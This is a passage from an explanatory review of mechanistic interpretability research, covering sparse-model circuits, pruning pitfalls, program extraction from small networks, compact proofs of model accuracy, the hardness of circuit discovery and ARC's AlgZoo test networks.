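Python strings can start with a single or a double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the right one has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer begin the work. One detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and the other tells the two kinds apart. With rounded numbers for illustration, their activations look like this:

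| Token | Quote detector | Quote classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer then has to find the opening quote and copy its type to the end of the string. The head multiplies a query from the current position by a key from each earlier position, attends most where the product is largest, and copies the value from there. In this head, the key comes from the detector and the value from the classifier, while the query is roughly constant.

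Suppose the product is 10 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 20) of the attention, or 99.9%. The head copies a value of almost exactly 1 after a double quote and −1 after a single quote. A positive value raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of the closing single quote.

This explains every step, including what determines which positions the attention head attends to, a step that the circuits traced with RelP leave out. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them, so the neurons and channels may do other things on other code. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes, but not all, keep a single meaning across ordinary code.

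A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

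The model did fail on long nested lists, and also when a comment contained an unmatched bracket. These failures are better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. But explaining each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the short account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels.

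### What the sparse models cost

At a fixed total size, models with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but were worse at predicting code. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and shrank its circuits, because the same number of connections was divided among more neurons. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

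Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which scattered weights would have to use. Training also calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it.

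They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Both were trained to predict well even when a calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

To test the bridges, they gave both models a string that began with a double quote, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. So the dense model has a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, but this doesn't show that it finds the opening quote the same way the sparse model does, or that its own neurons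 are readable.

### Circuits that the model may not use

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated much of this work with models trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- After "when Rita was at the store," the model should continue with "she".
- After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", it should continue with "him".
- At the end of a short sentence, it should choose between a full stop and a question mark.

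The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the circuits looked readable. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. But four further findings suggest that the pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 for a similar loss. Training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the pruning optimiser must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

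Pruning also removed important steps. In the original model, one attention head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were close to zero on every token except names.

Some nodes also changed meaning. One activated negatively on women's names in the pruned model but positively on men's names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

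The pruning examples for "him" and "her" always paired a man with a woman, so matching the first person's gender and choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. The two rules give different answers on new sentences where both people have the same gender, such as "When Leo was at the store, Samuel urged". The original model chose correctly on 81% of such sentences, so it must usually have matched the first person's gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on them.

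Normalisation can also let pruning produce misleadingly small circuits. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer to a residual stream of length 10. After normalisation, the signal is 2/10, or 0.2. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes but shrinks the stream to length 0.5, the signal is 0.1/0.5, which is also 0.2, so one node appears to contribute as much as all 20 did. Freezing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger, although it improved their answers on new sentences in only one of the two models tested.

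*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found something similar in image models from which researchers had removed weights after training. With the normalisation held fixed, the circuits of four such models contained a slightly larger share of all nodes than the dense model's, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Sparse weights alone evidently don't guarantee simpler computation, though removing weights from a finished model is different from training it with few weights.

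These findings are a serious problem for the pruning method, though less so for weight-sparse training itself, as acknowledged in the replication. The replication also used zero as the value of ablated nodes, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used each node's average. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which any node outside the circuit should be replaceable with its value from any other text.

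One commenter, who works on splitting networks' weights into simple parts, had seen similar problems there. The commenter suggested ablating random or deliberately harmful selections of the nodes outside the circuit, so that an optimiser can't choose a set whose errors happen to cancel. The bracket circuit passed a different kind of test by predicting new mistakes of the whole model. Researchers could apply this test to any explanation, however they found the circuit.

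### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python conditions describing when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

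A condition counts as good if restoring the weight only where the condition holds recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only where the condition doesn't hold recovers at most 25%. The condition must also hold for no more than half of all tokens and keep working on ten new samples of text.

By this standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the code model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in a sparse model from the replication. A dense model with the same architecture as the replication's sparse model scored 1.5%, and Pythia-70M, which is also dense, scored 0.4%. Sparse training therefore seems to make a model's parts more readable, even if pruning sometimes misrepresents how they work together. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the code model still had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that a condition on nearby tokens can't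 express. And a successful condition shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

The study also shows how much a neuron's description can leave out. One neuron in the code model fires mainly on numbers and has nine input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers.

### Using fewer neurons at a time

Another approach limits how many neurons can be active, without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, a five-layer model trained on children's stories keeps only the eight strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

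GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the network's neurons. In a detection test, where guessing scores 50%, the descriptions scored 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Broad descriptions can score well on this test, but the test was the same for all three models, so the differences between their scores are still informative.

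The neurons also formed small circuits. Eleven neurons, including one for hunger, were enough to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Fourteen of 15 further circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

The cost was in width. The dense model with equal performance had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Across 35 models, the loss followed a simple formula:

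loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This would be expected if polysemantic neurons come from compressing a large network with readable neurons into a smaller one.

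Making a network more organized doesn't always make its neurons easier to read. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image models to group related activity in nearby neurons. The parts responsible for an answer became more concentrated, but standard scores of how readable single neurons are didn't change.

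### Is the cost unavoidable?

If a dense network performs better by storing several features in each neuron, preventing this must reduce its performance at a fixed size. Results from the softmax linear unit fit this prediction. Performance fell when the design discouraged storing several features in one neuron, and recovered when normalisation made this possible again. The evidence is circumstantial, because normalisation may also have improved training for unrelated reasons.

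But a larger network doesn't have to take much more computing power, because it can leave most of its neurons unused at any one time. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built language models in which a small gating network chooses eight neurons at a time from a very large pool. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers. For the same computing power, the models predicted text about as well as or better than models with ordinary MLP layers or larger experts. The inactive neurons still take up memory, but they need little calculation.

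This suggests that the hundredfold increase in compute for weight-sparse training comes from that particular method on current hardware, and is not needed for readable networks in general. It is weaker evidence about readability itself, because Schug examined only a small four-layer model trained on children's stories and mostly looked at groups of active neurons. These groups formed recognisable clusters for things like names and punctuation, but Schug did not measure how many single neurons had a clear meaning. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a readable design with a "modest interpretability tax", but only at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

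There is little evidence that training for readable neurons works in frontier models, and most of the softmax linear unit's benefit disappeared at 50 billion parameters. The raters may have needed more than two minutes to recognise the more sophisticated concepts in that model, or the method may have stopped working. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

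The researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way. Gao, posting as leogao (2025), hopes for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which could help develop a general theory of cognition. Having to train a new model is a downside of the method, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but the researchers accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the existing sparse models remain unexplained.

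For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse model with bridges for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. This would take far less computing power than explaining everything the model does. The bridges would have to do much more than in the two tests so far, which changed one channel at a time to influence a quotation mark and a colon.

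## Can a program recover the whole algorithm, and is there only one to recover?

The circuits for quotation marks and brackets each explain one choice that a sparse model makes. A complete account would give the network's procedure for every input. For very small networks, a program can sometimes find such a procedure without human help.

### From a trained network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a program called MIPS that turns trained recurrent networks into Python code. These networks read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a vector that carries whatever they need from earlier items. One function, f, computes the new state from the old state and the next item. Another, g, computes the output from the state. MIPS works in four steps:

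1. It trains networks of many sizes on a task and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies that network without changing what it does. Where possible, it describes the hidden state in coordinates that make many weights zero or nearly whole numbers, and then rounds them.
3. It collects the hidden states from many runs and tries to rewrite them as integers or bits.
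4. It lists what f and g do to these integers or bits, and searches for the shortest formulas that fit.

Suppose the state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each state is 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then work with k.

In the network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching clusters to pairs of bits and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output and the other the carry. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, the program is:

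output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which give 0 and carry 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carry again give 0 and carry 1. The last carry gives 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. This is ordinary column addition, which MIPS found in the network's states without being given an example of such a program.

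MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to explain a network that worked. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that it did not. Today's language models would presumably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo. But a program guessed from examples explains only the task, because the network may use a different method.

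Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes the hidden states nearly formed a grid, but noise led MIPS to assign a few of them the wrong integer, and no simple formula fitted the resulting table. In other cases, such as deciding which number has appeared most often, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no separate states to find. MIPS also failed to extract programs for addition in base 3 and for finding the largest number seen so far. Michaud and colleagues suggested extending MIPS to continuous variables, transformers and much larger networks.

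A program that passes every test could still be wrong on other inputs, so Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs, to show that the code for the binary adder correctly adds any two binary numbers. They had to do this by hand.

### Explanations as short proofs

Proofs can also be used to grade explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count an explanation as good if it leads to a short proof that the network is highly accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer, so it had no neurons. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

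The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. In the sequence 10, 50, 48, 3, the number 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48, or 92% of the total. In 50, 49, 49, 49 it gets only 53%, so the model has less room for error.

One can prove the model's accuracy with no explanation at all, by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Knowing how the model works allows shorter proofs:

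| Proof | What it checks | Operations (roughly) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers, assuming the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding parts | The same | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the model is right when any one of the smaller numbers fills all the spare positions, a mixture of those numbers can't make it wrong. This shortcut cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

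The sub-cubic proofs also use the explanation that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the most harmful one is present. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation because it sets the unexplained parts to the values that make the model perform worst.

The last two rows of the table show that a little understanding can double the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The trick is similar to the following example. Suppose the proof needs the lowest possible value of f + g, where both depend on which of two cases holds. In case P, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11, depending on a third number. In case Q, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 10. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0, because it takes f from P and g from Q. Someone who knows that g depends mostly on the case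 can move its average in each case, 10.5 or 0.5, into f. Then f becomes 10.5 in both cases and what remains of g is at least −0.5, so minimising them separately gives 10.

The method works on explanations from any source. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. The bounds also reflected how well the explanation fitted each model. Among the 151 transformers, those whose attention depended more purely on size tended to get higher bounds from proofs that assumed it depended only on size.

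However, small errors can ruin a proof. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, and the bound became useless. Ten unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can rule that out. Two of the proofs that needed little computation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the models were right almost every time. A weak bound can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or just that nobody can give a short proof that the errors stay small. The problem would probably be worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

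### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

Suppose a network receives two bits, x and y, and has to say whether they differ. It has four neurons:

A = ReLU(x − y), B = ReLU(y − x), C = ReLU(x + y), D = ReLU(x + y − 1)

It answers "yes" when A + B + C − 2D is above 0.5.

| x | y | A | B | C | D | A + B | C − 2D | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
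| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finding the smallest circuit that gives the right answers is easy here, because there are only 15 groups of neurons to try. With 100 neurons there would be about 10³⁰ groups. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask whether any method can avoid such a search. They study networks made only of MLP layers, and distinguish local questions, about given inputs, from global ones, about all possible inputs:

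| Question | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most k neurons that gives the same output alone? | Hard | Harder still |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Can copying at most k activations from another run produce that run's output? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | Hard | Hard |
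| Which neurons fire on one set of inputs and not on another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Which circuit gives the same output and contains a neuron it can't do without? | Easy | Unknown |

"Hard" here means NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can answer the question for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Checking whether a behaviour would survive the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group is also hard in general, but manageable when the group is small.

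The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which one can find by removing neurons until the output changes and then putting the last one back. On the input (1, 0), the toy network still answers "yes" with A and then B removed, but not with C removed too. Restoring C leaves a circuit of C and D in which C is indispensable. D does nothing on this input, so the circuit isn't the smallest possible. C alone would be correct here but wrong on (1, 1), where its activation is 2. Adolfi and colleagues think programs such as ACDC search in roughly this way, and that this explains why their circuits often contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

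These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, but one might still work on trained networks. Training may produce networks with more convenient structure, such as many circuits that do the same job, which would make one quicker to find. Several of the local questions can also be translated into logic problems that existing solvers often handle well in practice, even though these problems are just as hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods give inconsistent circuits.

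The hardness results matter less for explanation than they may seem to. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons for verb agreement were useful even though nobody knows whether 150 would have been enough. An explanation needs the right neurons, and a few extra ones mostly just add reading time. Questions about all inputs look harder than questions about given inputs, which is more worrying because a complete account has to cover all inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an attempt at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

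### Several algorithms that fit equally well

Even an exhaustive search may not show which algorithm a network uses. The toy network contains two circuits that give the right answer on all four inputs. One, made of A and B, checks whether either bit is larger than the other, and the other, made of C and D, counts the ones and subtracts two if both bits are on. Taken alone, each circuit passes every interchange intervention for its own procedure, so causal abstraction gives no basis for choosing between them.

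Two procedures can also fit the same neurons. Suppose one procedure first works out how many bits are on, and another first works out whether the bits differ. If each stores its intermediate result in all four neurons together, copying those neurons' values from another run always gives the answer that both procedures predict. Searches of very small trained networks have likewise found several algorithms that match a network perfectly, and several places in a network where one algorithm fits.

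Such ambiguity also arises outside artificial cases. Yavuz found two non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each switch a language model's answer. MIPS produced two programs from a network that adds the last five numbers in a list. The one made without the simplifying step tracks five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483. The other stores the five numbers and adds them. The programs describe the same network in different coordinates, but the simpler one is obviously the better explanation.

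One response is to test explanations more strictly. Removing A and B from the toy network changes none of its answers, so an explanation that includes only A and B fails the completeness test, as does one that includes only C and D. The full explanation is that the network computes its answer twice, once with each pair. Preferring the simplest program, as MIPS does, rules out needlessly complicated explanations. It also helps to compare more than the final answers. The two formulas for modular addition, with and without the factor that depends on a − b, give the same answer but imply different margins over the wrong ones.

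The alternative is to accept several explanations, provided that each one predicts what the network will do and how to change it. This is reasonable as long as they agree on the inputs that matter. If the toy network receives 0.4 and 0.4, A and B predict "no", while C and D give 0.8 and correctly predict "yes". If it receives 0.3 and 0, each circuit alone scores 0.3 and predicts "no", but together they score 0.6 and the network outputs "yes". Explanations that seem interchangeable on ordinary inputs can therefore both be wrong on an unusual one. In this network, only the explanation that includes all four neurons is right.

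### Networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny recurrent networks and transformers to use as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

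ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the model on examples. Unlike a proof, the estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case. ARC asks whether the estimate is at least as precise as one made by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also counts, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation has to take for granted. The total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the model.

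The networks that ARC studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. An idealised version with weights of 1 and −1 shows how it works:

| After reading | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | ReLU(x₀) | ReLU(−x₀) |
| x₁ | ReLU(x₁ − x₀) | ReLU(x₀ − x₁) |

If the list is 3, 5, neurons 1 and 2 hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0. Neuron 1 raises the score of the first position and neuron 2 that of the second, so the network correctly picks the first. The trained version has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC deduced this error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, while measuring it would take tens of thousands of runs. The explanation assumes about 40 bits of facts. More than half of those bits specify that certain pairs of coefficients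 are almost equal, and training probably had to make them so.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its neurons keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
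| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons hold similar quantities, including the maximum with one recent number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design.

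This network has neurons with exact, readable descriptions, and an algorithm for its task is known, but nobody at ARC could derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from the descriptions and the algorithm. Running the network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes only about 30 million multiplications. ARC would consider matching that a major breakthrough.

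Readers who commented on *AlgZoo* made some progress. One found that a formula using the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, explained 99.2% of the variance in four neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. That reader's later account uses a separate matrix for each pair of positions, so it is more a list of cases than an algorithm.

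There may be no short algorithm to find. In an earlier public challenge, Stephen Casper trained a transformer on a secret rule and asked people to recover it. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, the winners found no pseudocode for the rule but made a strong case that finding it would be intractable, and Casper marked the challenge "solved" with an asterisk. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* sets similar monthly exercises on small networks, such as a network that counts the different symbols in a list.

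ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a program that estimates the average output of a network with random weights by tracking the approximate distribution of its activations from layer to layer. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the program sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling using less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare to find by sampling.

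The method works because activations in wide random networks are close to normally distributed. Training creates specific departures from this distribution, and the program doesn't identify which ones to track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that finding them will probably require access to the training process. If so, a program that receives only the finished weights may lack information it needs.

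In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Even if ARC succeeds, the result might not be an algorithm that anyone can read. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not" interpretability, because a program could deduce what a network will do through a calculation that no person could follow.
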